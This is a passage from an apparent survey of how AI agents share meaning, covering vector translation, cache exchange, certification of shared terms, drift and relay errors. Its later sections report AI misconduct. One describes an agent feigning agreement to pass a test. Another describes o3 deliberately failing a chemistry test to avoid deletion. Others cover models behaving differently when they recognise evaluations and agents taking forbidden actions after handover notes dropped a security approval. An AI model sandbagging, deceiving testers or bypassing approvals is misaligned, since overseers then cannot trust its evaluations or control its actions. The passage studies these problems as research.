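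With feedback, the agents' expectations do not have to agree, but the number of meanings must be below 1/(λα), a limit that does not apply without feedback. For λ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, which Blythe and Fisch used in some of their simulations, the limit is 2,000. Above it, early guesses fail so often that lucky ones do not have time to spread.

Agents therefore need feedback if they disagree too much about what the topic is likely to be. Differences in what they find salient are a disadvantage because they lower A. The model replaces feedback with something like common ground, which the agents with the light and the switch lacked because neither could see what the other saw. It also describes how a population develops a new vocabulary, but not how two agents can translate between vocabularies they already have.

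### Translating messages by the beliefs they produce

Neural networks that learn to cooperate often send each other vectors, lists of numbers that people can't read. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, tried to translate such messages into English. One of their tasks was a game in which two cars must cross a junction without seeing each other. Matching a network's message with whatever a person would say in the same situation can mistranslate it, because the message might give the car's position while the person announces a turn.

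They decided that two messages have the same meaning if they would lead a listener to the same beliefs about the sender's situation. Let x be what the sender observes, y what the listener observes, and z the message. By Bayes' theorem, the listener's belief is

p(x | z, y) = p(z | x) p(x, y) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′, y), summed over all possible observations x′.

The best translation of a message is the phrase that gives a listener the belief closest to the one the original message would give, averaged over the contexts in which the message is likely to occur. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference between the two beliefs and is zero if they are identical.

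Andreas and colleagues deliberately matched beliefs instead of actions. In a version of their example, the sender sees a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon, and the listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small". The sender's language has a word for each shape, but the listener's has only "few sides" and "many sides". If the sender says "hexagon", the translation "many sides" leaves the listener undecided between the hexagon and the octagon, and its divergence from the truth is ln 2 (about 0.69). The translation "few sides" makes the listener pull the right lever but wrongly believe that the shape is a triangle. Its divergence is infinite, so the method selects "many sides". That translation is better for a person who wants to understand the sender, even though it sometimes leads to the wrong lever.

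They proved that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average divergence between the matched beliefs is at most D, a listener who acts sensibly on the translation loses at most √(2D) in reward compared with one who knows the sender's language. For D = 0.02 the loss is at most 0.2. The bound is uninformative once D reaches 0.5, because √(2D) is then at least 1, the largest possible loss.

The procedure has four steps:

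1. Record people playing the game. For the driving game, the researchers collected nearly 400 games with more than 2,000 messages.
2. Fit one model that predicts which phrase people use in a given situation, and another that predicts which vector the network sends.
3. Sample many situations and calculate what a listener would believe after each vector and each phrase.
4. Translate each vector into the phrase with the smallest average divergence.

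To test the driving translations, the researchers gave a listener a message and two possible situations and had it guess which one the sender was in. They used a simulated person in place of human listeners, and it agreed with real people 77 per cent of the time in this game.

| Sender and listener | Right guesses |
|---|---|
| Two networks, no translation | 85% |
| Person and simulated person, no translation | 77% |
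| Person to network, translated | 61% |
| Network to simulated person, translated | 57% |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent, and a more conventional translation method scored 45 per cent in both directions. In another test, a network drove alongside a replay of a person's recorded moves and translated messages. It completed 67 per cent of games, the same as with the conventional method, and 64 per cent with random translations.

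The method recovers some of the meaning in the driving game, but not much. It did better with colours, where the simulated person identified the right colour slightly more often from the network's translated messages than from people's own descriptions. It can only choose among phrases that people used in the recorded games, so it cannot express a strategy that nobody described. It also needs access to the sending network and a good model of the situations in which the network sends messages. However, a person can check a translation against the sender's actual situation.

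### Translation without matched examples

In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) used less information. They trained pairs of networks on a game in which the sender sees a photograph and the receiver has to pick it out of ten. Each message had six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and the receivers were right 71 to 80 per cent of the time. They gave the translation program a collection of these messages and a separate collection of English captions, with no indication of which caption went with which message. The program learned partly by translating in one direction and then trying to recover the original.

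Levy and colleagues present this as the first translation of such a code without matched examples. They describe the 2017 work as relying on such examples, but Andreas and colleagues did not have matched translations either. Andreas and colleagues did know the situation behind every message, whereas Levy and colleagues' program had to rely on the structure of the two collections. This can work if wrong translations tend to produce implausible English, as in the theory of translation that Goldwasser and colleagues developed with whales in mind.

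The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with human captions, on a scale up to 100. The translations scored between 6.1 and 9.2, compared with less than 0.1 for messages from untrained networks. The same translation method scored 5.7 on Chinese captions, though it had far fewer of them to learn from. The researchers also used a program that rates how well a text fits a picture. Human captions scored 0.29, the best group of translations 0.19, and translations of the untrained networks' messages 0.15. By this measure, the best group's improvement over the untrained networks was less than a third of the human captions' improvement.

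The English translations usually captured the main subject of a photograph but missed details, and sometimes added things that were not there, such as "and a mouse". These additions are hard to spot because the English is fluent. The conditions were favourable because the English captions described the same set of photographs that the networks had seen. How well the message for a photograph translated from one code did not predict how well it translated from another, even when the networks had learned both codes in the same game, so a translator for one pair of networks may be useless for another.

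Levy and colleagues suggest testing a translation by translating it back into the networks' code and checking how much of the message the receiver can still recover. This would reveal lost details. But if the translation consistently swapped "left" and "right", translating it back would undo the swap, so the error would show up only when the translation was compared with the photograph.

### Semantic channel equalization

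A map can also convert one network's vectors into another's without passing through a human language. Radio engineers use equalization to undo the systematic distortion a signal picks up on its way to the receiver. In *Latent Space Alignment for Semantic Channel Equalization*, Hüttebräucker, Sana and Calvanese Strinati (2024) treat a mismatch between two learned codes as the same kind of distortion.

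In one task, the sender sees a scout and a treasure on a grid and sends the scout two numbers, which define a point on a plane. The scout moves right, down, left or up depending on which region of the plane contains the point. Pairs that learn separately divide the plane differently, so a point that means "up" in one code may mean "left" in another.

The researchers paired each region in the sender's code with each region in the scout's, and for every pair they calculated a simple transformation that moves as many points as possible from the first region into the second. They then compared two ways of choosing among the transformations. One preserves meaning, so that "up" in the sender's code lands in the scout's region for "up". The other chooses whichever is likely to produce the best move.

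Both methods performed nearly as well as pairs that had learned together, and choosing by the best move worked better. But that method uses an estimate of how good each move is in the situation the sender sees, so some of its advantage may come from correcting the sender's poor decisions rather than from translation. It makes the choice that Andreas and colleagues rejected for the hexagon, and a person who watched only the scout's moves could not tell what the sender had meant.

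There are only four moves, so a person can check the whole map by comparing each region with the move it produces. This is possible because the researchers defined the regions by the moves, a choice they acknowledge limits what the codes can express.

### Language models that exchange internal states

Each layer of a language model produces a vector called a hidden state for every token (a word or part of a word). It also computes two more vectors per token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache for the model to use as it generates text (*Beyond tokens*, 2026). An agent that sends text sends none of these vectors, so the receiver has to compute its own from the words. According to *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), deployed multi-agent systems still communicate only in natural language. Researchers are testing whether agents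 can save time and lose less information by exchanging internal states directly.

Passing on internal states is simplest between copies of the same model. *KVMARK* (2026) describes a system in which one agent hands its entire cache to the next, which continues as if it had produced the cache itself. In *Agent Primitives* (2026), the receiver joins the sender's cache to the cache of its own instructions and renumbers the positions so the two form a single sequence. Copies of a model can thus pass on their internal states, which Humboldt denied that people could do with states of consciousness. The copies may still act on the same states differently because their instructions differ.

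Different models need a translation between their caches. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) uses a learned transformation to convert the sender's cache into one the receiver can use. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication* cites earlier findings that a simple learned map is often enough to connect two networks, as one would expect if their representations tend to converge.

*Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) improved on an earlier converter that worked token by token, so it required both models to have read the same text. The new converter sends a summary of what the receiver does not yet know. When both models had the same text, a 13-megabyte version could be more accurate than the earlier 956-megabyte converter. When the texts differed, the new converter raised one measure of accuracy by 7.5 per cent and the share of exactly right answers by 23 per cent, and was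 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text. The researchers describe these experiments as early.

Other results are less encouraging. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) cites a controlled study in which exchanging internal states matched text but never beat it. It also cites an audit that found a group's overall accuracy does not measure how much the internal messages contributed. Agents may seem to be communicating when the channel carries very little information and the receiver is solving the problem alone.

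One test for this is to replace the sender's cache with one from an unrelated problem. If the receiver does just as well, it was not using the message. If it does worse, the message mattered, but the test does not show what the message meant.

*KVMARK* proposes a watermark that reveals whether anyone has altered a cache on its way between agents. Like a checksum, this protects only the form of the message. When agents exchange text, a person can check it for ambiguous words, even if the receiver might understand them differently. A person cannot read a cache, and although they could ask the receiver to describe it in words, they would have no original wording to compare with the answer.

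## Testing shared terms before agents rely on them

Agents that communicate in ordinary words can test in advance whether they apply those words to the same things. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for this. A tester gives two agents the same events, asks each whether a term applies, and certifies the term if the agents rarely contradict each other. When the agents later have to agree on a decision, they use only certified terms.

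### Stimulus meaning

The protocol is based on the evidence that Quine allowed his linguist. The linguist asks "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence for a given speaker as a pair of sets, the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent and those that would prompt dissent. Some stimulations belong to neither set, such as a glimpse too poor to judge by. To translate the sentence, the linguist looks for an English one with nearly the same stimulus meaning.

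Quine at first identified a visual stimulation with a pattern of light reaching the eye. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains that people have different sensory nerves, so it is unclear what it would mean for two of them to receive the same stimulation. Quine's eventual solution was to ask whether the occasions that dispose one person to assent also dispose the other to assent, whatever happens in their nerves. Schoenegger and colleagues likewise define stimulus meaning by public events, such as images or transactions, so the agents' internal representations can be entirely different.

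Stimulus meaning can differ from what people ordinarily call meaning. Two English speakers may understand "bachelor" equally well, yet only one assents to it on seeing a certain man's face, because only one knows that he is unmarried. Assent to "red" depends much less on background knowledge, but many terms that organisations care about are more like "bachelor". If only one agent knows that an applicant has defaulted before, the agents may disagree about whether the applicant is "high-risk" even though they mean the same thing by it, and the test would reject a term they share. The tester can prevent this by including the applicant's history in the event, so that both agents judge from the same information.

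The tester also has to present the event in a form that does not depend on the word being tested. Suppose the robot has "left" and "right" swapped. If the tester shows the robot and the dispatcher a photograph of a street and asks whether the bakery is left of the bank, they will contradict each other. They will agree, despite the swap, if the tester instead gives them a sentence stating that the bakery is left of the bank.

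### The certification protocol

Each event has a public identifier. The tester records every verdict in a ledger to which people can only add, so that a third party can repeat the calculation. An agent can assent, dissent or give a neutral verdict. For each term, the tester counts three things:

- n, the events on which at least one agent assents or dissents;
- k, the events on which both do, which are the ones that allow a comparison;
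- c, the events on which one agent assents and the other dissents.

The observed contradiction rate is c/k. The true rate may be higher, so the tester calculates an upper confidence bound, u. The term passes if

u ≤ τ and k/n ≥ ρ<sub>min</sub>,

where τ is the highest contradiction rate the tester will tolerate and ρ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest acceptable share of comparable events. For example, suppose that at least one agent gives a definite verdict on 80 events, both do on 60, and they contradict each other on 3. The observed rate is 5 per cent, but the upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about 12 per cent, so the term fails if τ is 5 per cent.

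A term can pass the test even if one agent gives mostly neutral verdicts on it. Schoenegger and colleagues required only 10 per cent of the events in their simulations to be comparable. Under that rule, a tester could certify "high-risk" after 600 cases in which one agent gave a definite verdict every time and the other did so only 60 times, provided they agreed on those 60. If a neutral verdict means in practice that nobody flags the case, the agents may act differently on many of the other 540. A tester should therefore set a much higher minimum for terms on which a neutral verdict has consequences.

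### The Wilson bound

The upper bound comes from a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

u = [p̂ + z²/(2k) + z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/(4k²))] / (1 + z²/k).

Here p̂ is c/k, and z depends on the confidence level. For a one-sided bound at 95 per cent confidence, z is about 1.645. If the agents never contradict each other, p̂ is zero and the formula simplifies to

u = z²/(k + z²).

For u to be at most 0.05, k must be at least 19z², or 51.4. A term with no contradictions therefore needs 52 comparisons.

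Schoenegger and colleagues state the guarantee as a theorem: if a term passes, its true contradiction rate is at most τ with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. This is not quite right, because the Wilson bound is approximate. If a term's true rate is just over 5 per cent, the chance of 52 comparisons without a contradiction is

0.95<sup>52</sup> ≈ 0.069,

so such a term passes about 7 per cent of the time instead of 5. An exact bound requires 0.95<sup>k</sup> to be at most 0.05, which takes 59 comparisons. The gap is similar when the tester finds a contradiction or two.

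| Contradictions found | Comparisons needed (Wilson) | Chance that a term just over 5% passes | Comparisons needed (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 6.9% | 59 |
| 1 | 87 | 6.4% | 93 |
| 2 | 118 | 6.2% | 124 |

This error is small, and a few more comparisons would fix it. A more serious problem is that the theorem treats a limit on the chance that a bad term passes as a limit on the chance that a term which has passed is bad. The second chance also depends on how many of the candidates were bad to begin with. Suppose a tester makes 52 comparisons for each of 1,000 terms. The agents never contradict each other on 100 of the terms, and their true contradiction rate on each of the other 900 is just over 5 per cent. All 100 good terms pass, but so do about 62 of the others, which make up 38 per cent of the certified vocabulary.

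Most of the terms that wrongly pass the test will be close to the threshold. If scores are spread evenly, the manager and the agent who set their cutoffs for "high-risk" at 0.5 and 0.7 contradict each other on 20 per cent of cases. Their chance of completing 52 comparisons without a contradiction is about one in 110,000.

The more terms a tester checks, the more likely it is that an unreliable one will pass. With 20 terms just over the threshold, at least one will pass 76 per cent of the time. To keep the chance of any such error at 5 per cent, the tester can divide δ, the allowed chance of wrongly passing a term, by 20. This raises the exact requirement for each term from 59 comparisons without a contradiction to 117. The guarantee also applies to each term separately. If a decision depends on four certified terms, and the agents contradict each other 5 per cent of the time on each, they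 may differ on as many as 20 per cent of decisions.

A low contradiction rate is weak evidence that agents share a term if the term seldom applies. Suppose two agents each pick 1 per cent of transactions at random and call them fraudulent. They almost never pick the same transaction, but they contradict each other on only about 2 per cent of transactions because they agree that nearly all the others are not fraudulent. With 400 comparisons, "fraudulent" would pass a 5 per cent threshold about 94 per cent of the time. The tester can avoid this by also calculating the contradiction rate among the events to which at least one agent applies the term.

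### Results with simulated agents and language models

Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with six colour words. Each run used 400 events to test the terms and 600 to measure how often the agents then disagreed. The threshold was 5 per cent. To imitate the variability of real models, they made 5 per cent of verdicts neutral and reversed 1 per cent of the rest.

| How the agents use the words | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms | Average number of certified terms |
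|---|---|---|---|
| Identically | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Differently for some words (moderate drift) | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| At random (high divergence) | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |

The remaining 2 per cent is about what the reversed verdicts alone would produce (2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0198), so under moderate drift the protocol removed nearly all the disagreement that came from differences in meaning. But even agents that used the words identically lost more than a third of their vocabulary, probably because the researchers tested each term on too few of the 400 events. With 100 comparisons, a 5 per cent threshold allows one contradiction, and a term with a true contradiction rate of 2 per cent passes only about 40 per cent of the time.

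Under high divergence, no term passed in 95 of the 100 runs. This is the right result for agents that share no meanings, but it means that disagreement fell from 40.7 to 1.8 per cent largely because the agents had no certified words left.

In a test with language models, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, to moderate online content. Each version learned from 150 examples, with a different mix of labels. The test covered six terms: "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". After 120 test scenarios with a threshold of 6 per cent, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. On 50 new scenarios, the two models disagreed 5.3 per cent of the time when they used all six terms and 2.6 per cent when they used only the two certified terms.

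This is weak evidence that the protocol helps real models. Two terms and 50 scenarios give at most 100 comparisons, so unless the 2.6 per cent is an average over several runs, it comes from one or two contradictions, and the improvement could easily be chance. The moderators also lost "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which they probably need more than "benign". Some of these terms may have failed only because the sample was small. At 95 per cent confidence, a term can have at most two contradictions in 120 comparisons and still pass, so a term with a true contradiction rate of 3 per cent, half the threshold, would fail about 70 per cent of the time.

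### Re-testing for semantic drift

Semantic drift is a change over time in what an agent means by a term. Fine-tuning, a model update or a new system prompt can cause it. Schoenegger and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning. A certificate issued before such a change gives false confidence, so they propose regularly retesting certified terms on recent events and withdrawing any that fail.

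In a simulation of 50 periods, one agent's usage changed in the tenth. When the certified vocabulary stayed fixed, disagreement on certified terms rose from 2.2 to 4.6 per cent. Re-testing removed the term that had drifted and brought disagreement back to about 2 per cent, but it also shrank the average vocabulary from 4.4 terms to 3.5.

The average of 4.6 per cent is below the 5 per cent threshold, so a tester who monitored only overall disagreement might not have noticed anything wrong. If a single term caused the whole rise and the agents used all their terms equally often, they must have disagreed on that term about 13 per cent of the time. Re-testing each term separately would reveal this. The agents may still rely on a drifted term until the next test, so it makes sense to re-test after every model update as well as on a schedule.

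Agents can also try to recover a term that failed, which Schoenegger and colleagues call renegotiation. The agent that has given more definite verdicts on the term is considered more "entrenched", and the other agent adopts its usage. The tester then retests the term on new events. In the simulation, this brought the vocabulary back to 4.0 terms. Schoenegger and colleagues describe the method as a sketch, and the rule for choosing between the agents is doubtful. An agent that processes thousands of cases will usually have given more verdicts than the one that sets the policy. If the agent processing cases has been reading "high-risk" too narrowly, the rule would make the policy-setter adopt the mistake.

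A published definition is better than a test for deciding whose usage should prevail. Yuan and colleagues favour translating between agents' terms using shared dictionaries, with numbered versions and a recorded rule for each translation, which makes changes to the definitions easy to trace. But a dictionary does not show whether agents follow its definitions. The Mars Climate Orbiter, for example, was lost even though its specification gave the right units. The two approaches work well together, since a test can check whether agents use a term as the dictionary defines it.

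### Phrases, contexts and unfamiliar cases

The protocol certifies single terms, but agents that agree on each word in a phrase may still disagree on the phrase. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". A tester can treat an important phrase as a single term, but there are too many phrases to test them all. A hundred words form 9,900 ordered pairs of different words, and testing every pair with 59 comparisons each would take 584,100 comparisons.

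The same word may also mean different things in different contexts, as "sensitive" does in medicine and in politics. If only one agent makes the distinction, Schoenegger and colleagues expect the term to fail the test. Whether it does depends on how many test events come from each field. If the agents contradict each other on every medical post and on nothing else, and 1 per cent of the test posts are medical, the term will probably pass. The agents will then disagree completely when a hospital starts using them.

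The bound applies only to events drawn in the same way as the test sample. A certificate for "high-risk" based on clear-cut cases gives no bound for an office that sends only borderline ones, however large the sample was. A tester can add cases where they suspect two readings might differ, as the manager did by asking whether someone who was away until Tuesday could attend the meeting. The tester should keep these results separate, because they do not estimate how often the agents will disagree in ordinary work.

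The threshold also gives every contradiction the same weight. Meanings are compatible only if they lead to acceptable actions in every case the task presents, but certification permits a small share of failures. A contradiction rate of 1 per cent may be harmless in sorting mail but disastrous if the contradictions include all the dangerous cases.

### Whether agents answer honestly

The protocol assumes that agents will go on using terms as they did in the test. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could feign agreement to get a term certified, then exploit the difference in meaning later. They argue that the agent would have to recognise the test, foresee how its answers affect what it can do later, deceive the tester consistently and then return to its real usage. They think this is probably beyond the systems of early 2026, but suggest surprise tests and hidden test events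 for more capable ones.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* offers some support for this view. It tested whether models could work out their situation and get around oversight, and concluded that the Gemini models of the time very likely could not scheme successfully in deployment.

However, models could already recognise some tests a year before the protocol appeared. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could identify tests of its alignment and often knew exactly what they were for. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this ability increases with model size. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model acting on what it expected a test to lead to. During a chemistry test, o3 found a note stating that high-scoring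 models would be deleted, worked out the right answers and deliberately failed.

A tester cannot rely on a model's answers to show that it has recognised a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. Given a test prompt and an ordinary one, a simple measurement of each model's internal state at the best layer identified the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign that it thought it was being tested. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real conversations, so the measurement may have picked up differences in style as well as awareness of being tested.

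An agent's recognition that it is being tested matters for certification only if it changes the agent's answers, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which peralice calls very tentative, in which a line was added telling the model that its task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With this line, Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of attempts, down from 34 per cent. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found no significant effect from simply telling agents that they were being evaluated. Telling them the purpose of the evaluation substantially improved their performance if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened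 it if it was not. These results may be compatible, since the line about measuring agent behaviour hints at the purpose of the test.

Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. A model can therefore behave differently in tests and in real use even when it is not trying to look good. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little indication of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

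Certification fails whenever an agent uses a term one way in the test and another way at work. This doesn't require elaborate planning or any intent to deceive. Schoenegger and colleagues list different behaviour under evaluation among the causes of diverging meanings. Their protocol is also easy to recognise as a test, because it consists of asking an agent whether "high-risk" applies to a numbered case. An agent might consider that question carefully in the test but apply a cruder rule when it has a thousand cases to process.

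A less conspicuous test would give both agents the same cases as part of their ordinary work and compare how they handle them. The tester could use the same formula, counting a contradiction whenever one agent flags a case and the other clears it. Two agents would have to do work that normally needs one, and an agent might still notice the test. But because the cases would come from the agents' actual work, the sample would also be less likely to be unrepresentative.

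## Misunderstanding in groups of AI agents

Schoenegger and colleagues' protocol certifies a term for two agents at a time. A team could still end up with incompatible meanings even if every pair that exchanges messages passed such a test. Small differences can add up as a message passes from agent to agent, and some contradictions appear only across several pairs.

### Errors along a chain

Suppose that agents A and B contradict each other on at most 5 per cent of a set of events, and that B and C do so on at most 5 per cent of the same events. If every agent answers yes or no to every event, A and C can contradict each other only where one of them contradicts B. Their contradiction rate is therefore at most

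0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10.

A and C disagree on 10 per cent of events if they disagree with B on different events, and on none if they disagree with B on the same ones. Each further agent in the chain can add another 5 percentage points, so the agents at the two ends of a chain of eleven could disagree on half of all events.

Even this limit no longer holds if agents may give neutral verdicts, as they can in the certification test. If B gives a definite verdict on only a tenth of the events, A and C could contradict each other on all the others without contradicting B. The limit also fails if the tester uses different events for the two pairs. A tester who needs to know whether A and C agree should compare them directly.

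Losses also build up when agents pass on a single message. If each of ten relays independently keeps the meaning with probability 0.98, the meaning survives all ten with probability

0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.82.

This assumes that no relay corrects an earlier mistake, but mistakes may cancel out by chance. If the only possible mistake is to swap "left" and "right", a second swap restores the meaning, and the message is right after ten relays with probability (1 + 0.96<sup>10</sup>)/2, or about 0.83. The assumption that agents make mistakes independently matters more. Copies of the same model probably misread the same messages, and if they all misread the same 2 per cent and nothing else, the other 98 per cent will stay correct through any number of relays.

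A requirement can also become weaker as agents pass it on, even if they keep mentioning it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a request to send a summary to a vendor and finds that the required security approval is missing. The note to the next agent mentions the approval but calls it a formality to complete later. The last agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

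Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 trials of this kind, all with a reviewer that had correctly identified the obstacle. The reviewer's finding always survived when the handover note carried it directly. After simulated compression over several steps, the finding was weakened or lost in 97 per cent of the notes, and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 32 per cent of trials. When the notes deferred responsibility for the approval, the finding was weakened or lost less often, in 77 per cent of them, but the last agent chose a forbidden action in 61 per cent of trials. These rates do not show how often requirements are weakened or lost in ordinary work, because the researchers chose conditions likely to weaken them. Another limitation is that, in the trials with several steps, one model simulated the whole sequence in a single response.

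Sun and colleagues then took 64 of the handover notes, nearly all of them damaged, and gave each to two executing agents. The agents chose a forbidden action 85 per cent of the time. Restoring the full statement of the obstacle reduced this to zero. Telling the agents to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6 per cent but left the notes unchanged. A good outcome therefore does not show that the note was intact, and the next agent to receive it may not have been told to check.

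Asking agents to be brief is an unreliable remedy for misunderstanding, because a short message can still omit what the next agent needs. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) compares five ways of passing one agent's output to the next, including short free-form summaries. The summaries worked well in some runs with 8-billion-parameter models but did worse than simpler methods with larger models.

### Translation loops

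An error in a chain may become visible if the message returns to where it started. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, describes three agents that design, make and price a beam. The design agent converts the length from metres to millimetres. The fabrication agent converts millimetres to inches, but divides by 25 instead of 25.4. The pricing agent correctly converts inches back to metres. A beam of one metre then goes through these steps:

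1 m → 1,000 mm → 1,000/25 = 40 in → 40 × 0.0254 = 1.016 m.

Forty inches is a plausible length for a beam, so the mistake is easy to miss when it occurs. It shows up only when someone compares the two figures in metres.

The general rule is that reversible translations are consistent with one another exactly when every loop of them returns each item unchanged. A network may contain a huge number of loops, but nobody has to check them all. One can choose just enough links to connect all the agents without forming a loop, use these links to express everything in one agent's terms, and test each remaining link against the result. If V agents form a connected network with E links, this takes

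E − V + 1

tests. The three agents with the beam need one. Ten agents with a separate translation for every pair have 45 links and need 36.

Heng planted 600 errors in artificial networks to compare methods of finding them. Checking agents one at a time or in pairs found none of the errors, and checking every loop of up to six links found 66 per cent. The full method found all of them, as it is guaranteed to do.

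Translations can be wrong even when the loop closes. If the pricing agent also took an inch to be 25 millimetres, it would convert the 40 inches back to exactly one metre. The records would agree, but a workshop that measured 40 inches with an ordinary tape would cut the beam 1.6 centimetres too long. If a loop fails to close, the failure does not show which link caused it.

Heng suggests avoiding loops where possible, for example by having all the agents translate to and from the vocabulary of one central hub. Ten agents would need only ten translations, and no message would pass through more than two. This prevents the agents' records from conflicting around a loop, but it removes the second route that could have exposed a wrong translation. A team that uses a hub therefore needs some other check on each translation, such as measuring an actual beam.

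Agreements, like translations, can fail around a loop. Suppose A and B agree to use the same version of a form, B and C agree to do the same, and A and C agree to use different versions. Any two of these agreements are compatible, but no choice of versions satisfies all three. Checking larger groups of agreements does not solve the problem in general, because for any group size there are longer loops in which every group of that size is consistent but the full set is not. Pairwise checks are enough if the agents' connections form a tree, such as a chain or a hub with spokes.

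### Hidden collisions between ontologies

Programs that match ontologies have produced loops that do not close. In a public evaluation, these programs link terms that mean the same thing in seven ontologies about academic conferences, matching two ontologies at a time. Heng looked for chains of links that start at one term, pass through other ontologies and return to a different term in the first. In the results of five programs, for instance, such chains equated "Author" with "Author of paper", which one of the ontologies lists as separate classes.

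Of 45 complete networks of links from 2018 to 2024, 23 contained at least one collision that no check of a single pair could find. A collision is only a warning, because an ontology may have two names for one thing. The 2025 results offer some evidence that the warnings are useful, since 42 per cent of the links in colliding chains were absent from a curated list of correct matches, compared with 27 per cent of other links. The list is incomplete, so not every absent link is wrong.

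Heng also gave the matching work to LLM agents. Each of 40 tasks contained a set of candidate links with a hidden collision, and the agents had to decide which links to keep. An agent given all the links and the rules removed every collision. When separate agents each handled one pair of ontologies, a collision remained in 9 of the 40 merged results. All the agents used the same model, GPT-6 Sol, so the difference came from showing each agent only some of the links. The rate would be lower in ordinary work, since Heng selected only tasks that had a collision.

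Finding a contradiction is easier than deciding which agent's interpretation to drop. A check of the whole network found all nine collisions, but every agent with a link in a colliding chain then dropped its own link. The team lost 47 links when removing nine well-chosen ones would have been enough, and the average score for accuracy and completeness fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

### Facts that no agent observed

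Some failures look like misunderstandings between agents but are caused by missing information, so agents could not prevent them by interpreting each other better. Suppose a customer asks a team of agents for a flight to Springfield and then cannot be reached. If nothing the agents have seen indicates which Springfield the customer means, they will have to guess, even if they understand each other perfectly and discuss the question at length.

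Heng's observation-aliasing theorem makes this exact. As before, let A(s) be the set of acceptable actions in situation s, and let O(s) be everything that the agents observe between them in that situation. The agents can have a rule that always leads to an acceptable action if and only if, for every possible observation o,

⋂ A(s) ≠ ∅, taken over all situations s in which O(s) = o.

For the rule to always produce an acceptable action, all the situations that look the same to the agents must have at least one acceptable action in common. This is because the rule depends only on what the agents observe, so it produces the same action in all of those situations. Conversely, if there is always an acceptable action in common, the rule can choose it.

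Agents can't use messages to distinguish two situations that look the same to the team as a whole. They compute their first messages from their observations, and later messages from their observations and the earlier messages, so the whole conversation is the same in both situations. Choosing at random helps only a little. If k situations look alike and no action suits more than one of them, the chances of success in the k situations add up to at most 1, so in at least one situation the chance is no better than 1/k. For example, agents that can't tell which of two Springfields is meant can't guarantee better than even odds of choosing the right one.

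If the agents can reach the customer, they can ask, which is acceptable in both situations. The answer is a new observation that lets them tell the two situations apart.

Heng showed GPT-6 Sol a log of 60 changes that three teams had made to a shared setting, and asked which version was current. With the full log, the model was right in all 40 tasks. When Heng hid the last event, which could have been any of three, the model was right in 12 to 17 tasks, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. None of the attempted fixes (more reasoning, a second agent as verifier, and a vote among five answers) did significantly better than chance. Adding one sentence that named the current version brought the score back to 40.

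This result was certain in advance, since the log was consistent with three answers. Models' behavior when a fact is missing is less predictable. In a companion study with 80 new tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 answered 76 times as though the hidden event had changed nothing. Another agent that received such an answer could easily mistake the assumption for a known fact.

The theorem suggests a way to tell missing information from misinterpretation after a team has failed. Someone can give a capable agent everything the team's members saw, in its original form. If this agent succeeds, the team had the information and lost it, perhaps because one member misread another. If the agent fails at first but succeeds when given a further fact, the team lacked that fact.

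However, the two kinds of failure overlap, because what a partner means by a word can itself be an unobserved fact. For example, a dispatcher may be unable to tell from messages alone whether a robot has "left" and "right" swapped. In that case, the theorem implies that no amount of conversation can guarantee that the dispatcher gives the correct order.

Teams can also fail when they have the information and understand it. Heng tested teams that had to share a limit of 20 commands. Ordinary teams exceeded it in all five runs, and teams that could see the running total exceeded it in four out of five. The overruns stopped when the software around the agents blocked the 21st command.

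### What failure studies show about meaning

Studies of how teams of LLM agents fail seldom separate these causes. The best-known taxonomy, by Cemri and colleagues, sorts failures into 14 types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished task. Their data set contains 1,642 annotated records of teams at work. Besides failures of meaning, the misalignment category includes agents that get stuck in loops with their tools.

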